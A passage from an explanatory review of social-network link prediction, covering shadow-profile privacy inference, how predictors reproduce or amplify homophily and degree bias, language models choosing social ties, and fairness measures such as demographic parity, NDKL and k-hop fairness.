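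A researcher has no way to check predictions about non-members. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, addressed this problem by retracing Friendster's growth and predicting people's sexual orientation and relationship status from members who had joined before them. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other.

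In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) repeated the test for location. They started with about 1,000 Twitter users and could locate 630 of them. They counted someone as a user's friend if the user had mentioned that person at least four times. For each user, they considered only friends who had joined Twitter before the user did and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts. They then guessed that the user lived in the most common city among those friends.

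This simple method identified the right city for 32% of users. Its median error was 69 km, compared with about 6,300 km for a guess based on randomly chosen users. Errors tended to be smaller for people with more such friends, but the relationship was weak. All these users eventually joined Twitter, and people who never join may have fewer friends there and be harder to locate.

Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that the friendships and email contacts of a social network's members are enough to predict many of the connections between non-members whom the same member knows.

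None of these experiments tested gender on its own. But the two-hop method needs only a list of a person's friends and the genders of those friends' other contacts, so in principle it would work for a non-member who appears in enough members' address books.

These studies show what a platform could infer, but Science News reports Garcia's caution that the results do not mean social networks are creating such profiles. The data needed to build them does exist, however. Sarigol and colleagues describe a bug, revealed in 2013, that showed Facebook was storing email addresses and phone numbers taken from other people's contact lists.

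### What friend suggestions could reveal

None of the attacks described above used a list of suggested friends, but such a list could still leak an attribute. A predictor that counts common neighbours ranks people by the same number that two-hop voting uses to weight them, so the people at the top of the list are those with the most weight in the vote, apart from existing friends. If a network has monophily, the gender mix of a user's suggestions should therefore help predict the user's gender.

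A predictor that uses the attribute directly could reveal far more. The crude predictor from the 100-person example scores A–A pairs at 0.10 and all other pairs at 0.05. If it shows each person ten suggestions, a member of A sees ten people from A. For a member of B, all 99 candidates tie, so the ten are chosen at random and have a 0.5% chance of all being in A. Anyone who saw a list of ten people from A could be 99.7% sure that its owner was in A, without seeing any of the owner's friends.

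The observer would need to see the list, which normally only its owner can see, and to know which groups the people on it belong to. Real predictors also combine many signals, so their lists would probably be less revealing than this one.

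## Why do link predictors reproduce group differences?

Link predictors give high scores to pairs of people who are close together in the graph, and in a homophilous graph members of the same group tend to be close together. A predictor can therefore favour same-group links even when its inputs don't include gender or region. *Revisiting Link Prediction* identifies three kinds of closeness that matter: local (such as shared friends), global (such as longer paths through the graph) and similarity of features. Homophily can raise all three for same-group pairs.

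A predictor reproduces a group difference if its suggestions show the same difference as the graph, and amplifies it if they show a larger one. Both can happen without homophily if one group has more links than the other.

### How each kind of predictor picks up the groups

For an A–A pair in the 100-person example, each of the 58 other members of A has a 10% × 10% chance of being a shared friend, and each of the 40 members of B has a 5% × 5% chance. The pair therefore has 0.68 common neighbours on average. The table gives the expected values for each group pair if links form independently at the stated rates.

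| Group pair | Link rate | Average common neighbours | Share of all links | Share of unlinked pairs with three or more common neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 10% | 0.68 | 53% | 73% |
| A–B | 5% | 0.39 | 36% | 25% |
| B–B | 5% | 0.25 | 12% | 2% |

A–A pairs are twice as likely to be linked as B–B pairs but have nearly three times as many common neighbours. The difference is much larger at the top of the list. About 68 unlinked pairs would have three or more common neighbours, and only one or two of them would be B–B. Because members of A have more friends to share, A–B pairs also have more common neighbours than B–B pairs, although the two are equally likely to be linked. Jaccard's coefficient partly corrects for the difference in number of friends, cutting the ratio between A–A and B–B scores from 2.8 to roughly 1.8.

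Random-walk methods produce embeddings that reflect group membership because a walker tends to stay within one group, and training gives similar embeddings to people who appear close together on the walks. *CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad et al., 2022) showed this by making walkers cross group boundaries more often in a Facebook graph from Rice University, which moved the embeddings of the two groups closer together.

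The strength of this effect depends heavily on assortativity. In the example, a walker that starts at a member of A has a 74.7% chance of being in group A after one step, compared with 60.6% for a walker that starts at a member of B. With two groups, each step multiplies the gap by the assortativity, so this gap of 14 percentage points shrinks to 2 points after two steps and 0.3 after three. At an assortativity of 0.8, the gaps after one, two and three steps would be 80, 64 and 51 points.

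This helps explain why Duddu and colleagues recovered location from random-walk embeddings much more convincingly than gender. However, the calculation assumes that everyone in a group has the same mix of friends. Walks could carry more information about gender than assortativity alone implies where monophily is strong or friendships form in single-gender clubs.

Matrix factorisation picks up groups because it must describe the whole graph with only a few numbers per person. Suppose the table of links held the three link rates instead of ones and zeros. With one number per person, the closest fit scores A–A pairs at 9.7%, A–B pairs at 5.7% and B–B pairs at 3.3%, so it underrates B–B pairs, whose true rate is 5%. With two numbers per person, the fit is exact: every member of A gets (0.224, 0.224) and every member of B gets (0.224, 0). The second number is effectively a group label, although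 nobody supplied the groups. In a real graph this small, chance clusters of links would probably hide such a weak pattern, and the scores would look more like the one-number fit. The label could show clearly in a larger or more segregated graph.

Graph neural networks can also learn group membership from the features of a person's neighbours. Kose and Shen (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adaptive Network Link Prediction*, explain that most neighbours in a homophilous graph have the same value of the sensitive attribute, so combining their features can make a person's embedding correlate with the attribute even if the attribute is not an input.

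But combining neighbours' features doesn't always make groups easier to tell apart. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a certain hobby. Averaging over a person's friends has two effects:

- It multiplies the 20-point gap between the groups by the assortativity. In the example, this leaves about 3 points.
- It divides the random variation between people by the square root of their number of friends. With eight friends, the standard deviation falls from 49 points to 17.

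The groups become easier to tell apart only if assortativity is greater than 1 divided by the square root of the number of friends. This threshold is 0.35 for people with eight friends and 0.10 for people with 100. Assortativity by country on Facebook is far above it, while assortativity by gender is often near or below it. The threshold is only a rough guide, because real neural networks also keep each person's own features and can learn more complicated combinations.

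Kose and Shen's results are consistent with gender having a modest effect. On Facebook graphs from three American universities, they measured how often a standard graph neural network predicted a link for same-gender and cross-gender pairs. The two rates differed by about 1 percentage point at UCLA and Berkeley and 6.6 points at Oklahoma. The profile data included gender, so the model may have used it directly.

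### How accurate scores produce one-sided lists

The crude predictor described earlier, which uses only each person's group and the three link rates, reproduces the group differences exactly in its scores. The scores add up to 177 expected A–A links, 39 B–B links and 120 A–B links, the same as in the graph. But the 100 pairs it ranks highest are all A–A, while A–A links make up 53% of the graph's links.

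Sorting the scores causes the amplification. Every pair with a 10% chance of a link ranks above every pair with a 5% chance. Even if the A–A rate were only 5.1%, the top 100 would still be entirely A–A.

The researcher could avoid this by picking 100 pairs at random, with each pair's chance of selection proportional to its score. About 53% of the pairs would then be A–A, but only 7.6 would be real links on average, compared with 10 in the sorted list. A researcher who judges the predictor by precision at 100 would therefore prefer the one-sided list.

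Separate lists for each person give a different result. With ten suggestions each, as in the earlier example, members of A see only people from A, although on average 25% of their actual friends are in B. Members of B see ten random people, because all their candidates tie. About six of the ten are from A and four from B, which matches the mix of their friends.

So the lists amplify homophily for group A, whose members are never shown a member of B, and reproduce the existing mix for group B. Across all 1,000 suggestions, members of A appear 842 times, or 14 times each on average, while members of B appear 158 times, or about four times each. Members of A have 1.6 times as many friends as members of B, but they appear in suggestions 3.6 times as often.

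The separate lists are better for B–B links than the single list. B–B pairs make up 16% of the suggestions, compared with 12% of actual links, because every member of B gets a list. Which groups lose out therefore depends on both the scores and how a platform uses them.

Real predictors give a range of scores within each group pair, so their rankings are usually more mixed. But one kind of pair can dominate the top of a ranking even if the scores for different kinds are similar, as Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) point out in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*.

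### Why better-connected groups get more predicted links

A group with more links can gain an advantage without any homophily. Suppose everyone in the example keeps the same number of links, but the link ends pair up at random, so assortativity is 0. The expected number of common neighbours for two people is roughly proportional to the product of their degrees. With average degrees of 7.9 in group A and 4.95 in group B, A–A pairs would have about 2.5 times as many common neighbours as B–B pairs. This partly reflects a real difference, because A–A pairs would also be about 2.5 times as likely to be linked, but sorting the scores would amplify that difference.

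Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, showed mathematically that a common kind of graph neural network has a similar tendency. Their argument concerns pairs within one social group, and "degree" here counts only links inside that group. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. When the network combines neighbours' features, it divides the contribution of person j to person i by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their degrees.
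2. In a group that is well connected internally and has few links to outsiders, repeated combining spreads information across the whole group. The total weight of person k's features in person i's embedding approaches √(dᵢdₖ) divided by the sum of all degrees in the group.
3. Everyone's embedding is then approximately the same list of numbers, multiplied by the square root of that person's degree.
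4. The dot product of two embeddings is therefore roughly proportional to √(dᵢdⱼ).

Two people who each have 16 friends in the group would score four times as high as two people who each have four. This result only approximates average scores, and it becomes less accurate as links between groups become more common.

The researchers compared the formula with trained networks on ten graphs. One was the Last.fm graph that Duddu and colleagues also used, with home country as the social group. On that graph, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94 for a network with four rounds of combining, and 0.68 for a network with two rounds and a learned scoring function in place of the dot product. The formula was least reliable for pairs with low degrees or dissimilar features, and it did not account for the negative scores that some same-group pairs received.

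This preference for high-degree people becomes a group difference if, for example, men have more links than women in the same field. In an illustration by Subramonian and colleagues, men in computer science average 3 links within the field and women average 1.25. If everyone had the average for their gender, the formula would score links to men 55% higher than links to women. A system could therefore suggest men more often even if it treated links between fields and links within fields equally.

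The theory also predicts that the degree effect should disappear if each person's embedding is built from a plain average of their neighbours' features. Subramonian and colleagues tested both versions on three graphs with sensitive attributes. The gap in the table is the difference in average predicted link probability between the two sets of nodes. The researchers calculated this difference within broader groups (players of similar age, papers in the same field, or clients with the same foreign-worker status) and averaged the results.

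| Graph | Nodes compared | Gap, standard network | AUC | Gap, plain averaging | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players on Twitter | From the US or overseas | 0.013 | 0.752 | 0.000 | 0.583 |
| Computer science papers | From the US or China | 0.145 | 0.778 | 0.090 | 0.758 |
| Clients of a German bank | Men or women | 0.045 | 0.912 | 0.015 | 0.883 |

Plain averaging gave a smaller gap every time, but also a lower AUC. For the basketball players, there was no gap, mainly because the network could barely distinguish links from non-links. The theory also predicted actual scores less accurately for plain averaging than for the standard network. The researchers suggest that very large differences in degree, such as those between celebrities and new users, make the approximation inaccurate. The results for bank clients are weak evidence about friendships, because the links in that graph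 connect people with similar credit accounts.

Subramonian and colleagues then added the gap as a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. For the standard network, the strongest version of this penalty halved the gap for papers, from 0.145 to 0.072, while AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.741. It removed the small gap for basketball players without lowering AUC. With plain averaging on the bank data, however, the gap rose from 0.015 to 0.029 and AUC fell.

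Standard tests may encourage this reliance on degree. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) found that a method using only node degree can score almost as well as possible on a widely used benchmark. People with many links appear more often than others in the true links, but not in non-links drawn at random. In the 100-person example, members of A make up 70.5% of link ends but only 60% of people. Degree therefore helps a predictor tell true links from random pairs, even if it does not indicate which of a user's likely candidates that user would befriend. The study proposes drawing the non-links so that high-degree people appear in them as often as in the true links.

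### Lower accuracy for links between communities

Predictors can also be worse at finding the cross-group links that do exist. In *Cross-links Matter for Link Prediction*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this for communities, which they identified with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph into densely connected clusters. They compared six graph neural networks on three graphs: who trusts whom on the review site Epinions, co-authorship among computer scientists, and which artists people listen to on Last.fm. On every graph, all six were better at finding links within communities than between them. The table shows Hits@50 for two of the networks and the share of links between communities, which is calculated from the published results.

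| Graph | Links between communities | GraphSAGE: within / between | LightGCN: within / between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions | 36% | 31.7% / 28.9% | 46.4% / 37.1% |
| Co-authorship | 24% | 69.3% / 14.6% | 86.0% / 47.4% |
| Last.fm | 34% | 32.8% / 14.8% | 38.2% / 16.6% |

Luo and colleagues suspected that the networks had too few links between communities for models to learn from. They added likely but unobserved links between communities to the training examples, which raised LightGCN's Hits@50 from 47.4% to 65.3% for co-authorships between communities and from 86.0% to 93.6% for those within them. Scarcity is therefore probably part of the explanation, but a gap of 28 points remained. Scarcity also can't explain why GraphSAGE's gap was 3 points on Epinions and 18 on Last.fm, because the two networks had almost the same share of links between communities.

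Much of the gap may come from defining the groups with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for clusters with many internal links. Two people in the same community will usually have more common neighbours than two people in different ones, so their link is easier to predict almost by definition. Gender and region are defined independently of the graph, so the gap could be much smaller for them, especially for gender.

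Luo and colleagues also found that, for 2,000 randomly chosen nodes on Epinions and in the co-authorship graph, the networks recommended a larger share of links within communities than those nodes already had.

### Language models as predictors of ties

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can use written descriptions of people to choose ties between them. Its training text may contain assumptions about who befriends whom, so it can favour some groups even without learning from a graph.

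Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million such choices from four models. Each simulated network began with four members. Each newcomer then saw 50 randomly chosen members, or all of them if there were fewer than 50, and picked three to connect to. When the list showed only how many links each member had, the models mostly picked the best-connected members, a strong form of degree bias.

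The researchers then added one attribute at a time. Politics had the strongest effect on average, while gender and education had the weakest. Even so, the choices by gender were far from balanced, with about 45% of all links going from a female newcomer to a female member and about 25% from a male newcomer to a male member. If half the newcomers were women, women chose women 90% of the time and men chose women 50% of the time. The network's assortativity would be about 0.38, higher than for any of the human gender networks tabulated earlier. Women would also receive 70% of the newcomers' links, giving them more connections than men.

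The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4o Mini produced networks with assortativity close to 1 for almost every attribute, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had a low value for gender. The test may also exaggerate the role of gender, because the models received only one attribute and a number of links for each person.

Gender mattered much less in a study that described people more fully. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-4.1 the gender, age, ethnicity, religion, politics and interests of the same 50 fictional people. The models generated 192 friendship networks. For each attribute, the researchers divided the share of same-group links by the share expected from random choice. Gender had the lowest ratio, which fell to 1.06 with one prompting method. If half the people were women, a ratio of 1.06 would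 mean about 52% of links were same-gender, compared with 49% by chance.

The ratio for politics stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 across four prompt languages. With 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, this means 77% to 88% of links connected members of the same party. Kilaru and colleagues conclude that this exceeds the political homophily observed on real platforms.

The prompt also affected which attribute mattered most. It was usually politics when the model chose friends for one person at a time, but often age when the model produced the whole network at once. Prompts in Hindi raised the ratio for religion to as much as 1.74, although the fictional people were the same. A platform that used a language model this way could therefore change which groups it keeps apart just by rewording or translating a prompt.

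Homophily can also appear when language models act as users. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose accounts are all run by language models. Another model rated how masculine or feminine each account's posts were each week. Accounts tended to follow others with similar ratings, and their posts also became more like those of the accounts they followed. This result shows homophily in writing style, which may differ from the gender that creators gave their accounts.

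In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and Bu (2025) asked several language models to recommend academic papers and scholars. The models favoured papers with more citations, but the study found no evidence that they disproportionately recommended scholars who were male, white or from developed countries. This doesn't contradict the results for simulated friendships, because recommending scholars to read is a different task from suggesting friends.

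None of these studies tested whether a language model could find hidden links in a real social graph. Kilaru and colleagues, for example, used fictional people, so they had no real friendships to compare with. The studies also used models that were no longer the strongest available by late 2026. They show that language models can propose ties along group lines, but not how well a current model would predict real friendships or whether it would favour some groups more than a graph-based predictor does.

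## How is unequal treatment in predicted links measured?

Researchers usually compare the average scores that a predictor gives to different kinds of pairs. They can include every pair or only the truly linked ones, and they can sort the pairs into two kinds or into many. Depending on these choices, the same predictions can look equal or very unequal.

### The two standard gaps

The demographic parity gap is the difference between kinds of pairs in the average predicted chance of a link. Let r(g) be the average score over all pairs of kind g, whether or not they have a link. The two-way version compares same-group pairs with cross-group pairs:

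gap = |r(same-group) − r(cross-group)|

Buyl and De Bie instead treat every group pair separately and take the largest difference:

gap = highest r(g) − lowest r(g), over all group pairs g

Two genders give three group pairs, and five continents give 15. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) describes the two-way version as a relaxed form of the criterion.

The equal opportunity gap has the same two versions, but it averages scores only over pairs that are truly linked. If the predictor gives yes-or-no answers, this average is the share of true links it finds.

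In the 100-person example, a perfect predictor gives all 336 links a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, so its average scores equal the link rates. These are 8.5% for same-group pairs (216 of 2,550) and 5% for cross-group pairs, which makes the two-way demographic parity gap 3.5 percentage points. The largest difference among group pairs is 5 points, because A–A pairs have a rate of 10% while A–B and B–B pairs have a rate of 5%. The equal opportunity gap is zero in both versions, since every true link scores 1.

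The crude predictor, which uses only people's groups, has exactly the same demographic parity gaps as the perfect one. Its equal opportunity gaps are 4.1 and 5 points, because it gives true A–A links a score of 0.10 and all other true links 0.05. Of the two measures, only equal opportunity distinguishes a predictor that identifies the actual links from one that uses only groups.

A gap means little unless researchers also report accuracy, because useless predictions can have a small gap. A predictor that gives every pair the same score, for instance, has no gap of either kind. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, found a practical example when they tested the CrossWalk method on a Facebook graph with gender as the attribute. Both two-way gaps were 0.00, but the AUC was only 0.57. A standard graph neural network had gaps of 0.00 and 0.02 with an AUC of 0.93.

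### Is it unfair to match the real graph?

Researchers disagree about whether a demographic parity gap is a sign of unfairness when the predictor is perfect. Buyl and De Bie warn that demanding parity can severely reduce prediction quality, and point out that in some applications a perfect predictor would not be considered discriminatory, because it reflects the truth. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. *FairLP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses both measures, and defends demographic parity on the grounds that it does not depend on the existing links, which may themselves be biased.

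The example shows how much parity can reduce accuracy. Suppose a predictor can identify every link but must suggest exactly 336 pairs, at the same rate for each group pair. It would have to suggest about 120 A–A pairs, 53 B–B pairs and 163 A–B pairs, leaving out 57 real A–A links and adding 57 pairs with no link. It would also now fail equal opportunity badly, because it would find 68% of A–A links and 100% of the others.

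It could satisfy both criteria by raising every rate to 10%. It would then suggest all 336 links plus 159 pairs with no link, so about a third of the suggestions would be wrong.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on why group B has fewer links. If members of B rarely have the chance to meet each other, the graph omits friendships they would have welcomed, and some of the 159 "wrong" suggestions could be good ones. Equal opportunity doesn't capture this because it counts only existing links. If members of B want fewer connections, parity would mostly give them suggestions they ignore. As with homophily, a single snapshot of the graph isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers who report only one of the two gaps therefore favor one explanation, even if they don't intend to.

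### What the two-way gap leaves out

The two-way gap averages A–A and B–B pairs together, so a high rate for one can cancel a low rate for the other. The second predictor in this table has almost no two-way gap, although it gives A–A pairs more than twice the average score of B–B pairs.

| Predictor | A–A | B–B | A–B | Two-way gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3.5 points | 5 points |
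| Uneven within groups | 6% | 2.7% | 5% | 0.0 points | 3.3 points |

The differences cancel out because there are more than twice as many possible A–A pairs (1,770) as B–B pairs (780). The average for same-group pairs is (1,770 × 6% + 780 × 2.7%) / 2,550, or 4.99%, almost equal to the cross-group rate of 5%. If the groups are two genders, a platform could pass a two-way test while suggesting far fewer ties between women than between men.

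Spinelli and colleagues add an intermediate version that sorts pairs by the group at each end. An A–B pair counts once for group A and once for group B, and an A–A pair counts twice for A. This amounts to comparing how many links the predictor predicts for a typical member of each group. The gap is 3.0 points for the perfect predictor and 1.5 for the uneven one, so this version does detect the imbalance.

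The versions can move in opposite directions. Spinelli and colleagues tested FairAdj, a method that adjusts link weights during training, on a citation graph whose papers fall into seven topics. Compared with a standard graph neural network, FairAdj's stronger setting cut the two-way parity gap from 53.5 to 32.3 points, but the gap between topics, measured by the intermediate version, rose from 13.6 to 23.0 points.

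A weakness of comparing every group pair is that the result depends on the two most extreme pairs. Seven topics make 28 group pairs, some of which have very few links. On this graph, the standard network had a gap of 88.3 points in demographic parity. Its gap in equalised odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it also compares false positives, was 100 points in every run. This is probably because some group pairs have only a handful of test links, so one or two mistakes can move their rate from 100% to 0%. The problem is much smaller for gender, which has only three group pairs.

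### The case against average scores

In November 2025, Mattos and colleagues argued that demographic parity is the wrong test for link prediction altogether. Their first objection is to the two-way version, which merges group pairs. It doesn't apply to the version that compares every group pair, which Buyl and De Bie had already used in 2020.

Their complaint about ranking is more serious because it applies to both versions. If A–A pairs score only slightly higher than other pairs, sorting can give them all the top places even though the demographic parity gap is close to zero.

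Mattos and colleagues therefore propose two properties that a fairness measure should have:

- **It preserves the mix of links.** The measure should treat every group pair separately, and should compare the mix of group pairs in the predictions with the mix in the original graph.
- **It takes account of rank.** The measure should count a departure from that mix more heavily near the top of the list, where a link receives more attention.

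To test how much rank matters, they fixed the number of pairs of each kind in a list and arranged the pairs in the best and worst possible orders. Every pair was a true link, so precision was 100% in both cases. The demographic parity gap was also identical, but the two orders gave each kind of pair very different amounts of exposure.

Their comparison of existing methods supports this. On a Facebook graph with gender as the sensitive attribute, nine of the ten methods had a two-way gap of 0.01 or less. For the same nine, NDKL, the rank-based measure they recommend, ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. The exact figures are uncertain because *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) found that the released code did not match the paper's definitions.

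Demographic parity may also seem to miss unequal treatment partly because of how researchers calculate it. Oldenburg and colleagues compared the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs within the top 1,000. Pairs near the top of a ranking tend to have high scores, so the gap between these averages will usually be small whatever the mix of pairs.

Acceptance-rate parity, an older measure that Buyl and De Bie also report, avoids part of the problem. It compares the share of all possible pairs of each kind that appears among the top predictions. In the crude predictor's top 100, the acceptance rate is 5.6% for A–A pairs and zero for the other two kinds. Buyl and De Bie summarise the differences by the variance of the rates. This measure would detect a list that consists only of A–A pairs, but it ignores the order within the list.

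### NDKL, step by step

NDKL stands for normalised discounted KL-divergence. Researchers first used it in 2019, in work on ranking candidates in LinkedIn's talent search. It compares the mix of group pairs with a target mix after every place in the list, and then takes a weighted average:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ D(k) / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1 to the length of the list

D(k) is the KL-divergence between the mix of group pairs in the first k places and the target mix. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all group pairs, where p is a group pair's share of those places and q is its target share. A group pair that has not yet appeared adds nothing. D(k) is zero if the two mixes are identical. Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1), which fall from 1 at the first place to 0.5 at the third and 0.29 at the tenth.

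In the 100-person graph, the target is 52.7% A–A, 35.7% A–B and 11.6% B–B, the shares of actual links. The calculation for a list of four pairs is:

| Place | Group pair | Mix so far (A–A / A–B / B–B) | Divergence D(k) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–A | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.641 | 1 |
| 2 | A–B | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.142 | 0.631 |
| 3 | A–A | 67 / 33 / 0 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A–B | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.142 | 0.431 |

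The divergences, each multiplied by its weight, add up to 0.859. The weights add up to 2.562, so NDKL is 0.859 / 2.562, or 0.34.

Oldenburg and colleagues also use attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which makes only one comparison. It adds up the weights of the positions each group pair occupies, converts the totals to shares, and sums their absolute differences from the target. For the list above, A–A pairs receive 58.6% of the attention and A–B pairs 41.4%, which gives an AWRF of 0.23. Lower is better for both measures.

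| List, from the top | NDKL | AWRF |
|---|---|---|
| A–A, A–B, A–A, A–B | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| A–A, A–A, A–B, A–B | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| A–B, A–B, A–A, A–A | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Four A–A pairs | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Four B–B pairs | 2.15 | 1.77 |

The first three lists contain the same kinds of pairs in different orders, and NDKL gives each a different score. But it rates a list of only A–A pairs as fairer than a list that is half A–B pairs, with the A–B pairs on top. AWRF reverses that order, so even measures with the same target and weights can rank lists differently by fairness.

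NDKL values are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the length of the list and the number of groups. The first place in a list can hold only one kind of pair, so it can never match a mixed target, and this mismatch affects the score more in a short list. MORAL, the correction method that Mattos and colleagues propose, had an NDKL of 0.22 over the top 100 pairs of their Facebook graph and 0.04 over the top 1,000. When Oldenburg and colleagues divided people on a credit graph into more age bands, NDKL rose steadily, and they attribute part of the rise to the way the formula accumulates deviations.

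### Fair compared with what?

The main objection to NDKL concerns its target, which Mattos and colleagues set to the existing mix of links. A low score therefore means that the predictor has not enlarged the graph's imbalance. As Oldenburg and colleagues point out, it does not mean that the graph was fair to begin with. If past discrimination shaped the links, a predictor that closely reproduces the pattern gets an excellent score.

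Acceptance-rate parity has a different target, equal rates among possible pairs, which in the example would require a list that is 36% A–A, 48% A–B and 16% B–B. A very long list with this mix throughout would have an NDKL of about 0.06, compared with zero for one that kept the graph's mix of 53%, 36% and 12%. Measured by NDKL, a platform that tried to give group B more opportunities would therefore look less fair than one that changed nothing.

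This is the same dispute as between demographic parity and equal opportunity. The formula doesn't require the existing mix, though. A researcher could replace it with the mix of possible pairs, or a compromise, and keep the useful sensitivity to rank. The existing mix is a reasonable target for checking whether software makes segregation worse, which is a narrower question than whether its suggestions are fair.

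NDKL also treats the output as a single list of pairs. The list's overall mix could match the target even if some people saw only members of their own group and others saw a wide variety. Detecting this difference requires a measure that is calculated for each person first.

### Disparity at each distance

Marey and colleagues propose measuring fairness separately at each distance in the graph, where distance is the smallest number of links between two people. A friend is at distance one, and a friend of a friend who is not a direct friend is at distance two. LinkedIn already labels suggestions this way.

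They argue that a predictor can pass a two-way parity test without helping segregated clusters. Suppose a graph has one well-mixed region and one cluster that contains only members of group A. A predictor required to suggest more cross-group links while staying accurate will favour the most plausible ones, which are mostly between people in the mixed region who already share friends. The two-way gap shrinks, but people in the segregated cluster gain nothing. They may be three or more links away from anyone in group B, so a test at distance three would reveal their lack of access.

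The k-hop fairness gap, where a hop is one link, takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each person, find everyone exactly k links away.
2. Add up the person's predicted scores with those who belong to group s, and divide by the number of people found in step 1. The result is the person's exposure to group s.
3. Average this exposure over all the members of each group who have anyone at that distance.
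4. Take the largest difference between two groups' averages, considering exposure to every group s.

Every person counts equally in step 3, so a few people with hundreds of connections can't dominate the result. Marey and colleagues measure the graph's own disparity by replacing every predicted score with 1, which makes exposure the share of group s among the people at distance k.

In the 100-person example, the graph's disparity at distance one is the 14-point difference between the two groups' shares of friends in A. At distance two, the disparity is less than 2 points if links form independently at the stated rates. Group A makes up about 68% of the people two links away from a member of A and 70% of those two links away from a member of B. But the crude predictor scores A–A pairs twice as high as A–B pairs, so average exposure to group A is 0.068 for members of A and 0.035 for members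 of B. The predictor's gap at distance two is 3.3 points, which is larger than the graph's disparity at that distance.

Assortativity can miss such patterns. Marey and colleagues build two artificial graphs, each with two linked hubs, one red and one blue. In the first graph, everyone else links directly to a hub, and each hub has equal numbers of red and blue followers. In the second, each hub's followers share its colour, and each follower links to one more person of the opposite colour. Both graphs have the same number of links of each kind and assortativity close to zero. When the graphs are large, the first has almost no disparity at any distance, while the second has a disparity of 0.5 at distance one and nearly 1 at distance three.

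Marey and colleagues prove that the two-way demographic parity gap is a weighted sum of the differences at each distance, so an advantage for same-group pairs at one distance can cancel a disadvantage at another.

### Do predictors copy the graph's disparities?

Marey and colleagues compared three standard predictors (node2vec and two graph neural networks) on several graphs. The predictors usually had the largest gaps at the distances where each graph had the largest disparities. Disparity was highest at distance one but also peaked at other distances, such as distance four among American political blogs.

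This match between predictor and graph is partly built into the formula. If a predictor gave every pair a score of 0.5, its gap at each distance would be half the graph's disparity, although it would treat all pairs identically. This seems to have happened on a graph labelled by research field, where three fairness-aware methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52 and the same gaps at the first six distances (0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10). Their two-way parity gaps were zero. The match therefore shows that unequal access persists, but it is weak evidence that the predictors learned to favour anyone.

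The overall level of the scores also affects the gap. On the political blogs, the fairness-aware method EDITS had a two-way parity gap of 0.06 but a distance-two gap of 0.47. A standard graph neural network had gaps of 0.20 and 0.29, respectively. EDITS may have treated the two sides less equally at distance two, or it may have given most pairs high scores. Dividing each gap by the average score at that distance would help to separate the two explanations.

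### What correcting each distance costs

Marey and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the disparities. One adjusts a trained predictor's scores, but only for pairs at the chosen distance. An optimiser looks for the adjustments that minimise

k-hop gap + α × (size of the adjustments)

where a larger α keeps the scores closer to the original predictions. The researchers chose α to balance the gap against AUC. The table gives results for one of the graph neural networks.

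| Graph and attribute | Distance corrected | Gap before | Gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, leaning | 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | 2 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| | 4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pokec, region | 1 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | 2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| | 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Facebook, gender | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
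| | 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| | 6 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Correction at distance one doesn't reduce prediction accuracy because it changes only the scores of links already in the training graph. It therefore can't change who appears in a list of new suggestions, so the large reductions in the first row for each graph have little practical value.

Correction lowers AUC most when it is applied to pairs at distance two. Friends of friends often become friends, so many of the hidden test links lie at that distance, and changing their scores directly affects AUC. A friend-suggestion system is also most likely to recommend these pairs. The loss depends on the predictor, however. For node2vec on Pokec, the same correction cut the gap from 0.26 to 0.06 and lowered AUC only from 0.79 to 0.77. Facebook had hardly any gender disparity to correct.

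Correcting one kind of disparity can also worsen another. On the political blogs graph, the distance-two correction reduced the neural network's two-way demographic parity gap from 0.20 to 0.13 but raised its equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.40. Across all the graphs, Marey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the k-hop gap and the two older measures.

Their other procedure adds links to the graph before training. At each step, it adds the missing link that most reduces the disparity at the chosen distance. A new link also changes the distances between other pairs, which affects disparity at other distances. Among the political blogs, reducing disparity at distance two also reduced it at distance one but increased it at distance three. Adjusting scores avoids this, because each pair has only one distance in the training graph.

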